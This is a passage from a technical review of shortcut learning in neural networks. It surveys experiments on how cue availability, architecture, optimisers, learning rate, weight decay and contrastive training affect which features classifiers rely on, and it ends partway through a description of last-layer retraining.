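In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues put each cue in its own half of the image. They joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, pairing a handwritten 0 with a car in one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck in the other. They then shuffled one half at a time across the test images to find out which half a trained network used.

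Four convolutional networks of different designs all reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Randomising the photographs did not change their decisions or visibly change the scores behind them, so a 0 above a truck scored about the same as a 0 above a car. The photographs were still highly informative, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without the digits.

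*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports similar behaviour with ten classes, each pairing one digit with one CIFAR-10 category, so the result does not depend on 0 and 1 being easy to tell apart. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the two-class experiment with a small fully connected network. Replacing the digit with one from the other class made almost every prediction wrong, while replacing the photograph made no difference.

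Yunis then retrained the network many times, in each round blocking the strongest directions in the weight matrices of earlier rounds. The first directions blocked were digit detectors. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on well over half of the images. The network could therefore use the photographs, but in ordinary training it had reached almost zero error without using them.

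### When the easier cue is the weaker predictor

In the experiments so far, a network that follows the easy cue loses no training accuracy, because no other cue is more accurate. Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would rely on an easy cue that predicted the label less well than a hard one, using lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first 16 entries of each list carry the easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carry a hard cue built on exclusive or (XOR), the rule that exactly one of two conditions holds, which no linear layer can compute. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue matched it from 50% to 100%.

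A five-layer network relied on the hard cue when the easy one barely predicted the label, so it could learn the hard cue from the 256 training examples. But when the easy cue matched the label in 80% of examples and the hard cue in 90%, the network already relied more on the easy one. If each cue matches the label independently of the other, the two disagree on 26% of the examples, and the hard cue is right in 69% of those cases. A learner that minimised its errors would follow the hard cue whenever they disagreed.

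Shah and colleagues found a more extreme case with lists of 50 numbers. One number is a *linear* cue, for which a single threshold separates the two classes. Each of the other 49 is a *seven-slab* cue, in which the classes occupy seven alternating intervals, so a rule needs six boundaries to separate them. The researchers define a cue's simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the best rule for it. They added noise to the linear cue until it predicted only 95% of the labels, while every seven-slab cue still predicted all of them.

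Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on ordinary test data. Randomising the linear cue lowered their accuracy to 50%, so the 49 perfect seven-slab cues contributed nothing. An extensive search over the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. The same kinds of network learned the seven-slab cues and reached 100% when the training data had no linear cue.

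The networks reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear cue alone allows. They had apparently memorised many of the noisy examples instead of learning a cue that would have classified them all correctly. Relying on the easy cue lowered accuracy by about five percentage points even on data with the same mixture as the training set, whereas in coloured MNIST accuracy falls only when the colours change at test time.

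Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a semi-transparent texture over CIFAR-10 photographs as a cue and graded its strength by varying how often it matched the category, from 10% (chance level) to 100%. The object always determined the label. They trained two convolutional networks from scratch and trained linear classifiers on seven fixed sets of features, most of them from networks pretrained on large image collections. The table gives the averages on images where object and texture conflict.

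| Texture matches category in training | Trained from scratch: follows object | Trained from scratch: follows texture | Fixed features: follows object | Fixed features: follows texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

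Networks trained from scratch followed a texture that matched the label a quarter of the time about as often as they followed the object, which always matched it. However, these networks named only 30.5% of the objects correctly even when the texture was useless. The object predicts every label in the dataset, but it helps a network much less if the network can barely recognise objects. With fixed features, which make objects easier to recognise, networks still followed the object more often than the texture at a 75% match, and stopped doing so only when the match was perfect. Availability therefore depends on the features a network starts with as well as on the image.

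### Changing size and noise

In the experiments above, a cue's difficulty is either assumed or inferred from how networks behave. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, varied the size and noise of cues to find out what makes them easy. They used ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours, each colour shown as a filled circle. Each class combined two features, shown as separate objects in the same image, such as a blue circle and a plus sign.

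They sorted the 45 possible pairs into nine training sets of five classes, with every feature appearing once in each set, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. Then they tested the networks on all 45 pairs. Suppose the blue circle belongs to class 1 and the plus sign to class 2. If the network assigns an image containing both to class 2, this counts as choosing the plus sign. The preference for a feature is the number of times the network chose its class, divided by the number of test images that contained it.

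The more pixels a feature covered, the more the networks preferred it. In one version, one colour, one shape and one texture were large and another of each was small, and the networks preferred the large ones. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no general advantage for colour, shape or texture.

Wolff and Wolff also varied the noise while holding pixel counts constant. When the hue of the blue circle varied more from image to image, the network chose it less often. Shifting its hue towards that of the green circle reduced the preference for both. Showing the blue circle in only some of the images of its class, which makes it less predictive, had the same effect. They sum up these results as preference equals signal minus noise, but the formula has no units or fitted weights and cannot predict a particular result.

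The effect of hue variation seems to conflict with the coloured-digit results of Nam and colleagues, who found that a tenfold change in colour noise left accuracy on decorrelated images almost unchanged. The colours in that experiment may have stayed far enough apart that the extra noise did not matter.

### A procedure with separate settings for predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues replaced images with a mathematical recipe in which the experimenter sets predictivity and availability independently. It makes each training example as follows, with subscript 1 for the shortcut and 2 for the core feature:

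1. Choose a label *y*, either −1 or +1.
2. Draw two hidden values, *z*₁ and *z*₂, from normal distributions with means *y*μ₁ and *y*μ₂ and variance 1. Within each class, the two values have a correlation σ.
3. Turn each value into a list of 100 numbers, *e*ᵢ = αᵢ*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is a random direction of length 1.
4. If desired, pass *e*ᵢ through ηᵢ layers of a random nonlinear network.
5. Add the two lists to get the input, *x* = *e*₁ + *e*₂.

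The means set the predictivity. The best guess from one feature alone is the sign of its hidden value, which is right with probability

ρᵢ = ½[1 + erf(μᵢ/√2)], so μᵢ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρᵢ − 1),

where erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. A predictivity of 0.90 needs a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 needs 1.04.

The amplification factor α and the number of nesting layers η set a feature's availability. *Amplification* represents repeating a feature many times or widening its range of values. *Nesting* passes the hidden values through nonlinear steps that preserve their order but that a network has to undo. Neither changes how well the feature predicts the label. An ideal classifier could undo amplification by dividing the feature by α, so if amplification changes how a network classifies its inputs, the cause is the network and its training.

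To see which feature a trained network follows, Hermann and colleagues feed it 900 inputs that cover the possible pairs of hidden values evenly. With each decision *ŷ* coded as 1 or 0, they calculate

reliance = (2/*n*) (|Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₁)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₂)|),

where *n* is the number of inputs. The result is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally. Subtracting the reliance of the best possible classifier gives the shortcut bias. For these distributions, that classifier is a linear rule, which linear discriminant analysis can find.

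For example, with predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, and the researchers' correlation of 0.6, the best rule weights the shortcut in proportion to μ₁ − σμ₂ = 0.27 and the core feature in proportion to μ₂ − σμ₁ = 0.66. The rule's reliance on the evenly spaced test inputs is about −0.67. A network with a reliance of zero would therefore have a shortcut bias of about 0.67, even though it appears to favour neither feature.

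Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on such data. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, it favoured the more strongly amplified one. With enough amplification, it favoured the shortcut even when the core feature was the better predictor. The bias was clear, for example, when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, and the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Networks also favoured a feature nested under fewer layers over one with the same amplification nested under more. The bias grew with network depth and was weaker in linear networks, which a theoretical analysis in the same paper helps to explain.

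These results show that availability can override predictivity, but not how often this happens elsewhere. In that example, the features differ in predictivity by only five percentage points, while the ratio in amplification is large. It is also unclear whether availability and predictivity remain separate inside a network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measured availability from a model instead of setting it in the data, and found that it rose as the shortcut became more predictive.

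Hermann and colleagues also turned the hidden values into pictures. Each image contains a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour encodes the shortcut and the square's colour encodes the core feature, so the two cues are the same type of feature and differ only in size. They made the circle one to five times its starting area of 400 pixels and trained a ResNet-18.

When the two colours were equally predictive, the shortcut bias increased with the size of the circle. With the circle at four times the relative size, the network was biased towards it even when its colour predicted the label less well than the square's. This is to be expected if both objects use the same colour scale, because a network that averaged the colour over the image would give the larger circle four times the weight of the square. To weight the square's colour by how well it predicts the label, the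 network would first have to distinguish the two shapes, so the use of a colour cue can depend on shape recognition.

### Whether colour is special

Colour outweighed shape in AlexNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-20, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, across two sets of images. The role swap on coloured digits also suggests that colour has the stronger influence. Image networks may have a particular tendency to use colour, which, unlike shape, is explicit in the red, green and blue values they receive as input.

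The other reading is that colour wins because it is usually large, simple to compute and consistent from image to image, and that any feature with these advantages would win too. The experiments favour this reading. Hermann and Lampinen, Shah and colleagues, and Hermann and colleagues all used lists of numbers, which contain no colours, and an easy cue still displaced a hard one each time. Position beat hue in DiagViB-6. The handwritten digit loses to colour in coloured MNIST, but when it is paired with a photograph it is the easier cue and wins just as decisively.

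Size alone cannot be the explanation. A cue has a clear pixel count only when each cue is a separate object, as in the images of Wolff and Wolff. In Trifeature, colour and texture cover exactly the same pixels, but colour was the easiest feature to decode and texture the hardest. In the images of Shah and colleagues, the photograph fills its half and the digit's strokes cover only part of the other, yet the networks ignored the photograph.

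The amount of computation a cue requires explains these cases better. A network can find an object's colour by averaging over its pixels, but detecting texture requires comparing neighbouring pixels, and telling a car from a truck takes still more steps. Size can then amplify a simple cue, because each additional pixel repeats the same signal. In coloured MNIST, colour is both easy to compute and present in every pixel of a stroke.

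Wolff and Wolff's stronger claim, that networks have no preference between types of feature once signal and noise are equal, goes beyond their evidence. They tested ten features in one type of network, and matched them by sorting them into three size groups. Their "colours" were filled circles, so the network could use the outline as well as the colour to detect that one of the colour features was present.

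No experiment has yet directly tested, on the coloured digits, whether colour owes its advantage to its size and simplicity. An experimenter could confine the colour to a few pixels, or spread it over two patches so that only the combination predicts the label, while keeping it equally predictive. If the explanation is right, colour should then stop being a harmful shortcut. The experiments described here support that prediction only indirectly, because they used other images and lists of numbers.

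### How the choice of images affects the ranking

Any ranking of cues also depends on which values the experimenter picks for each cue. Three similar shades of red, for example, would make colour a much harder cue than red, green and blue, which are far apart. Eulig and colleagues call their choice of classes arbitrary, so they do not present their ranking as a general measure of how well each property serves as a shortcut. Wolff and Wolff's finding that similar hues weaken each other supports this caution.

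Texture is the clearest example of a cue whose rank changes between experiments. Networks relied on it less than on shape in Trifeature, and less than on any other cue in DiagViB-6, where it appeared only on the object. In the images of Park and colleagues, texture covered the whole picture, and networks trained from scratch relied on it more than on the object.

Networks also follow texture more often than shape in a widely used set of test pictures that give an object of one category the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Wolff and Wolff found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21.4% of the cases where it followed either cue. When they removed the texture from the background but kept it on the object, the same network followed shape in 66.3% of cases. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) likewise attributes the original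 texture-bias result to the area the texture covers rather than to an intrinsic preference.

Nearly all the tests in this section use images with contradictory cues, which may be rare outside the laboratory. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that such images measure which cue dominates when two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network that follows colour when it conflicts with shape may still correctly read a digit without colour.

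The cues in the artificial images are also separate and easy to label. In a photograph of a bird, colour, texture and outline overlap, and an experimenter cannot set their amplification or nesting. Hermann and colleagues therefore then altered the backgrounds of bird photographs, where they could change properties such as size and colour but had to infer availability from the network's errors.

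## How architecture, optimiser and training settings change the choice

Networks trained on the same images can learn different rules, depending on the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that computes each change to the weights), the learning rate (which scales those changes) and the objective (the quantity that training minimises). In one experiment, changing only the learning rate raised a network's accuracy on decorrelated images from 42% to 96%. Other settings have smaller or less consistent effects, and some studies have found effects in opposite directions.

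### Depth, width and activation functions

Hermann and colleagues also used their synthetic lists to find out which properties of a network make it favour an available feature. They trained fully connected networks of various depths and widths on the same dataset, in which the shortcut was slightly less predictive than the core feature but much more strongly amplified. Shortcut bias rose with depth, but they report no comparable trend for width.

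They also varied the activation function, which a network applies to the output of each hidden unit. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Tanh squeezes all values between −1 and 1. A linear network leaves the values unchanged, so it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut had 32 times the amplification, networks with ReLU or Tanh units had a larger shortcut bias than linear ones. A single hidden layer of ReLU or Tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

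The best rule for these data is linear, so nonlinear units could not have improved on it. But many core features require nonlinear units. On Hermann and Lampinen's lists of zeros and ones, for example, a linear network could use only the easy feature. Removing the nonlinearity can therefore reduce the bias only when a linear rule can use both features.

### Perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers

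Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network), a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They added a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels to each training image, in a position that depended on the class, and measured how much accuracy fell when the test images had no patch. On all four datasets, the transformer lost the most accuracy and the convolutional network the least.

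This ranking may be specific to cues that depend on position. A convolutional network detects a white patch the same way wherever it is, and has to compute its location in later layers. A perceptron has separate weights for every pixel, and a vision transformer receives the position of each part of the image as an input. Convolutional networks can still learn positions, as Eulig and colleagues found with a ResNet-18. When Scimeca and colleagues made colour one of several matched cues, the predictions of all three types of network followed colour almost completely.

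The fall in accuracy also depends on how well each architecture can classify ordinary images. Accuracy with the patch was nearly perfect throughout, so a network that could reach only 60% on CIFAR-10 without any shortcut would lose about 40 points or more. Suhail and Sethi do not compare their networks with controls trained on images without patches, so part of the ranking may reflect how well each architecture classifies ordinary images.

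In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared perceptrons and transformers on artificial features with adjustable predictivity and difficulty. Each feature is a list of *d* bits, and the network has to discover which of them, about half, are relevant. The feature's value is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. With *d* = 4, this rule is the exclusive or of two of the four bits. The rule becomes harder to learn as *d* grows. Paren lowered a feature's predictivity by making it disagree with the label in some examples.

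When there was only one feature to learn, the transformers handled noise better than the perceptrons but handled complexity worse. With 8,000 examples, both reliably learned noiseless features of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the perceptron reached 22 bits. The transformer did worse with the larger dataset if the number of training steps stayed the same, because it could no longer fit even its training examples in that many steps. Training for more steps removed much of this problem.

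Paren found that transformers and perceptrons behaved similarly when given two features, although one might expect transformers to use a simple, noisy feature over a complex, reliable one more often. Paren gave both networks an 8-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 and a second feature of 6 to 12 bits, with a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. Both used the better feature when they had at least 80,000 examples.

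The perceptron and the transformer differed when a perfectly predictive feature competed with five easy ones, each right 60% of the time. If the errors of the easy features are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it had ten bits or more. When every training batch contained new examples, so that memorising them was useless, the perceptron improved but the transformer often did worse.

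The networks differed in more than architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a lower learning rate. It also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Paren says the results reflect these choices as well as the architecture.

### SGD, Adam and Muon

The simplest common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the gradient *G* of the loss on a small batch of examples at each step and changes the weights *W* by −η*G*, where η is the learning rate. Weights with large gradients therefore move much further than weights with small ones. Adam reduces this difference by dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. A simplified version of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

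Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, evens out whole directions of change instead of individual weights. For each weight matrix, one step works as follows:

1. Add the current gradient to a fraction μ of the previous total: *G*ₜ = μ*G*ₜ₋₁ + ∇*L*(*W*ₜ).
2. Write the total as *G*ₜ = *USV*ᵀ, its singular value decomposition. This splits the matrix into separate directions, and the numbers in *S* give their strengths.
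3. Replace every non-zero strength with 1 and update the weights: *W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − η*UV*ᵀ.

Muon approximates steps 2 and 3 because computing the exact decomposition every time would be too slow. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, SGD moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both.

These differences could affect shortcut learning if a shortcut dominates the gradient early in training. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argue that SGD favours simple features and that Adam is less prone to this. They prove it for a small network that separates clusters of points in two dimensions. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one dimension, while the sign-based version of Adam learns a bent boundary that uses both. The bent boundary is closer to the best possible one, although in one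 of their simulations it raised test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

The differences were larger in their experiments with images. They trained networks to separate MNIST zeros from ones and twos, adding a small red patch to the zeros and a green one to the other digits, then swapped the colours at test time. A network that relied only on the patch would score 0%, and one that relied only on the digit would score 100%. A two-layer network scored 66.6% after training with SGD and 86% with Adam.

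Vasudeva and colleagues also used images that join a digit to a photograph. The digit predicted the label in 95% of training images and the photograph in all of them. The lowest accuracy for any combination of digit and photograph class was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so Adam reduced reliance on the digit but was far from removing it. On four benchmarks of natural images and text, Adam again did better on the group with the lowest accuracy.

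Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that SGD can also be the better choice. They added a single bright pixel to each MNIST image, at one of ten positions that depended on the digit, and trained a small convolutional network on all ten digits. They evaluated it in four ways:

| Test images | Correct answer | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Digit with its usual pixel | Digit | The network can use at least one of the cues |
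| Digit without a pixel | Digit | It can recognise digits when the pixel is missing |
| Digit with another digit's pixel | Digit | It follows the digit when the cues conflict |
| Digit with another digit's pixel | Digit that the pixel stands for | It follows the pixel when the cues conflict |

At the default brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer than the one trained with Muon. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training for 100 epochs instead of ten did not change which cue SGD favoured. Adam, like Muon, did worse than SGD.

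The ranking of SGD and Muon reversed when Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter. SGD gave higher accuracy than Muon on digits without a pixel when the pixel had been dim in training, but lower accuracy when it had been bright. The researchers found a similar reversal, in a comparison that included Adam, when only 90% or 95% of the training images had a pixel.

They explain this by the order in which the optimisers learn features. In a simple linear network, gradient descent learns a component of strength *s* in time proportional to 1/*s*, so it learns strong components first. With a simplified version of Muon, all components grow at the same rate, and the time is proportional to √*s*. If one component is four times as strong as another, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker component as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long. When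 the pixel is dim, the digit is the stronger feature, and it helps that SGD learns it first. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns the shortcut first, and learning both features together is better.

This account could also reconcile the two studies. The coloured patch of Vasudeva and colleagues covers four pixels instead of one and has only two versions, so it may be a strong cue, like the brighter pixels. This is a guess, because the experiments also differ in network type and number of classes. The optimisers also differ in that Dragutinović and colleagues used weight decay with Muon. Their brightness test also compares the highest accuracy each network reached during training, and a developer without test images like these would not know when to stop training to get that accuracy.

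### Learning rate

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that a higher learning rate usually reduced reliance on the shortcut, up to the point where training became unstable. They used the ten-class Colored MNIST of Nam and colleagues and a new dataset, Double MNIST. Each Double MNIST image has a dimmer digit on the left that determines the label and a brighter digit on the right that is the shortcut. In both datasets, 2.5% of the training images were conflicting.

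They trained every network until it classified all its training images correctly, so the differences in the table do not come from a failure to fit the data. The supplement to *Large Learning Rates* gives the lowest and highest accuracy on decorrelated images across the learning rates tested:

| Network | Colored MNIST: lowest | Colored MNIST: highest | Double MNIST: lowest | Double MNIST: highest |
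|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Small convolutional | 88.2% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6% | 85.3% | 43.1% | 96.1% |

The learning rate barely mattered for the fully connected network but changed ResNet50's score by 31 points on Colored MNIST and 54 on Double MNIST. It can also determine whether a larger network seems more prone to shortcuts. On Double MNIST, ResNet50's lowest score was 43 points below ResNet18's, but their highest scores were almost equal. On Colored MNIST, ResNet50 was still worse at its best setting, but by only five points. Comparing networks of different sizes at a single learning rate could therefore make an effect that depends on both size and learning rate look like an effect of size alone.

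Differences in learning rate can also distort comparisons of optimisers. The gap between Adam and SGD on the coloured patches was about 19 points, while changing the learning rate alone shifted ResNet18's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 23 points. Dragutinović and colleagues chose the best-performing learning rate for each optimiser, which makes their comparison fairer. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates also helped with Adam.

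Other settings produced differences of similar size. ResNet18's accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% across batch sizes, and from 68.4% to 91.2% across values of momentum, which controls how much of the previous steps carries over into the next. The best result in these experiments, 94.3%, came from combining a high learning rate with a penalty on large weights. Colour remained harmful at every setting tested.

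Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to how cross-entropy treats confident mistakes. Suppose a two-class network follows colour on every image and scores its chosen class *k* higher than the other. The loss is log(1 + *e*⁻ᵏ) on an aligned image and log(1 + *e*ᵏ) on a conflicting one. With *k* = 1, these values are about 0.31 and 1.31, so if 2.5% of the images are conflicting, they contribute about 10% of the total loss. With *k* = 5, the values are about 0.007 and 5.0, and the same images contribute about 95%.

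A high learning rate makes the weights and scores grow quickly. The network therefore becomes confident in the colour rule early, and the images that conflict with the rule come to dominate the gradient, which then pushes the network away from using colour. With a low rate, this push is weaker, and the network can keep the colour rule while memorising the exceptions. Test results support this explanation: networks in which conflicting images reached a larger share of the loss during training also tended to have higher test accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers do not regard their explanation as complete.

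Suhail and Sethi found the opposite in their experiments with white patches, where large learning rates increased reliance on the shortcut for all three architectures. However, the patch always matched the label in their training images. A network that follows the patch therefore makes no confident mistakes during training, so the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues describe cannot operate. A high learning rate might then only help the network learn the easier cue sooner. Repeating the experiment with a few images in which the patch conflicts with the label could test this explanation.

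The studies also disagree about longer training. Suhail and Sethi found that accuracy without the patch kept falling as training continued. Barsbey and colleagues found that further training made little difference once a network had classified all its training images correctly. The absence of conflicting images may again explain the disagreement, but the two studies also used different networks and shortcuts.

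### Weight decay

Under weight decay, a network can keep a large weight only if the loss keeps pushing it up. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this can make a network abandon a shortcut. They assume that the rule based on the shortcut needs larger weights than the rule based on the core feature, and that the network learns the shortcut first. Weight decay then gradually moves the network towards the core feature, and the time this takes is proportional to

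(1/ηλ) log(*V*ₛ/*V*꜀),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, and *V*ₛ and *V*꜀ are the sums of the squared weights that the shortcut rule and the core rule need. According to this theory, weak decay leaves the shortcut in place, moderate decay removes it after a delay, and strong decay prevents the network from learning.

The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured border. The border's colour matched the object's category in 95% of the training images. The table gives accuracy on photographs without a border. It shows a range for the small convolutional network because the researchers tried several values of λ within each group.

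| Network | Weak decay | Moderate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

ResNet18 did best with moderate weight decay, as the theory predicts. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread across the batch, improved ResNet18's accuracy at every decay strength. The small network did best with weak decay, although Truong and Truong describe its accuracy as highest at moderate strengths. Its delays also did not follow the predicted inverse relation to the decay strength, λ.

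The theory is also inconsistent about its main assumption. Truong and Truong define the shortcut rule as the one with larger weights, but elsewhere they argue that networks reach it first because its weights are smaller. If the second claim were true, weight decay would favour the shortcut.

When the border always matched the category, the small network scored 10.2% on photographs without a border, which is no better than guessing. Truong and Truong regard this as confirmation that a perfect shortcut prevents the change to the core feature. However, the result fits the theory poorly. This is the clearest case in which the shortcut and core rules both fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay should move the network to the rule with smaller weights. The theory could still be right if the delay was longer than the 200 epochs of training, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

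Weight decay did not help on two datasets of natural photographs either. As the decay increased, accuracy on the worst group fell slightly on one dataset, from 89.1% to 87.0%, and stayed between about 7% and 9% on the other. Moderate decay may help some networks with some shortcuts, but these results do not support a general rule for setting it.

### Contrastive learning

All the networks discussed so far in this section learned from labels. Contrastive learning uses a matching task instead. The experimenter makes two altered versions, or views, of each image by cropping it and changing its colours. The network then learns to produce similar outputs for views of the same image and different outputs for views of different images. If *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* are its outputs for two views of the same image, the loss for that pair is

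−log [exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *zₖ*)/τ)].

Here, sim is a measure of similarity, *k* runs over all the other views in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar views.

A network can solve this task using any property that identifies the image. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so the network may match them without recognising the object. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, shifts the colours at random to prevent this. Without that step, its features are much less useful for recognising objects.

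Chen, Luo and Li (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied how one feature can suppress another in contrastive training. They put two MNIST digits on each image, keeping one at 20 × 20 pixels and making the other progressively larger. They then trained a ResNet-18 and used linear decoding to test how well its features identified the 20 × 20 digits. The table gives the accuracy.

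| Width of the larger digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, accuracy on the small digit fell close to that of an untrained network when the other digit was three times as wide. The lower temperature only delayed this decline. The larger digit remained easy to identify throughout. Wolff and Wolff also found an advantage for large objects in supervised networks, but here the learned features retain almost no information about the small digit.

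Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they laid MNIST digits over ImageNet photographs. As they used a larger number of different digit images, SimCLR's features became better for identifying digits and much worse for identifying objects. Supervised training on the object categories was almost unaffected. The digits apparently had no relation to those categories, so they helped the network match views but not predict labels. Changing the objective therefore also changed which feature was predictive, so the result does not show that labels protect a network against shortcuts.

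In a third experiment, they added extra channels to each image containing a random number in binary form, identical in both views. A few bits made the features much less useful for recognising the original digits. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 images, so in a batch of about that size a network can match most views from the number alone. The extra bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Training it to reconstruct images favours keeping information about the digit even when the random number already identifies the image.

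### Comparing the settings

None of these studies swapped the roles of colour and digit. So they can show how much a setting changes the harm from a particular shortcut, but not whether digits would ever become a harmful shortcut for a network that has to identify colours. The most direct test would be to repeat Nam and colleagues' role swap with several architectures and learning rates. The table lists the existing results and the evidence that conflicts with them.

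| Setting | Effect on shortcut reliance | Data | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | Increases it | Synthetic lists of Hermann and colleagues | Larger ResNets did no worse on Double MNIST at their best learning rates |
| More units per layer | No reported trend | The same lists | None in these studies |
| ReLU or Tanh instead of linear units | Increases it | The same lists | None, but linear networks cannot use some core features |
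| Type of image network | Highest in transformers, lowest in convolutional networks | Four image datasets with a patch, used by Suhail and Sethi | All three types followed colour almost completely in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues |
| Transformer instead of perceptron | Little difference with two features; transformers did worse with several | Bit patterns of Paren | None in these studies |
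| Adam instead of SGD | Reduces it | Digits with a coloured patch, and other data used by Vasudeva and colleagues | Adam did worse than SGD when the shortcut was a dim pixel |
| Muon instead of SGD | Increases it for a dim pixel, reduces it for a bright one | MNIST with an added pixel, used by Dragutinović and colleagues | None in these studies |
| Higher learning rate | Reduces it | Colored MNIST, Double MNIST and other data used by Barsbey and colleagues | Increased it when a patch always agreed with the label |
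| Longer training | Increases it | Four image datasets with a patch | Little change on Colored MNIST once the network fitted its training data |
| Moderate instead of weak weight decay | Reduces it in ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 with coloured borders, used by Truong and Truong | No benefit in a small convolutional network or on two sets of natural photographs |
| Contrastive instead of supervised training | Makes a large digit suppress a small one | Pairs of digits used by Chen and colleagues | None in these studies |

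## What the network represents and what its output uses

A network that labels a red 7 as a 3 may have failed to detect the shape of the 7, or it may have detected the shape but given more weight to the colour. Accuracy on conflicting images is equally low in both cases, so it shows whether the output follows the core feature but not whether the network's activations encode it.

### Linear probes and last-layer retraining

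Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor *e* turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, *e*(*x*), and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. These sums are called logits, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A feature can therefore be present in *e*(*x*) but have little effect on the answer.

A linear probe tests whether a feature is present in a network's activations, here *e*(*x*). It is a linear classifier trained to predict the feature from those activations while the network is frozen. Hermann and Lampinen used linear probes for their results on Trifeature. The competing features must vary independently in the probe's training images, or a probe for digits could predict the digit from colour. Some features can be decoded before the network is trained, so the probe's accuracy on new images means little without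 a control, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

Last-layer retraining uses nearly the same procedure to repair the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Compute *e*(*x*) for a smaller set of images in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.
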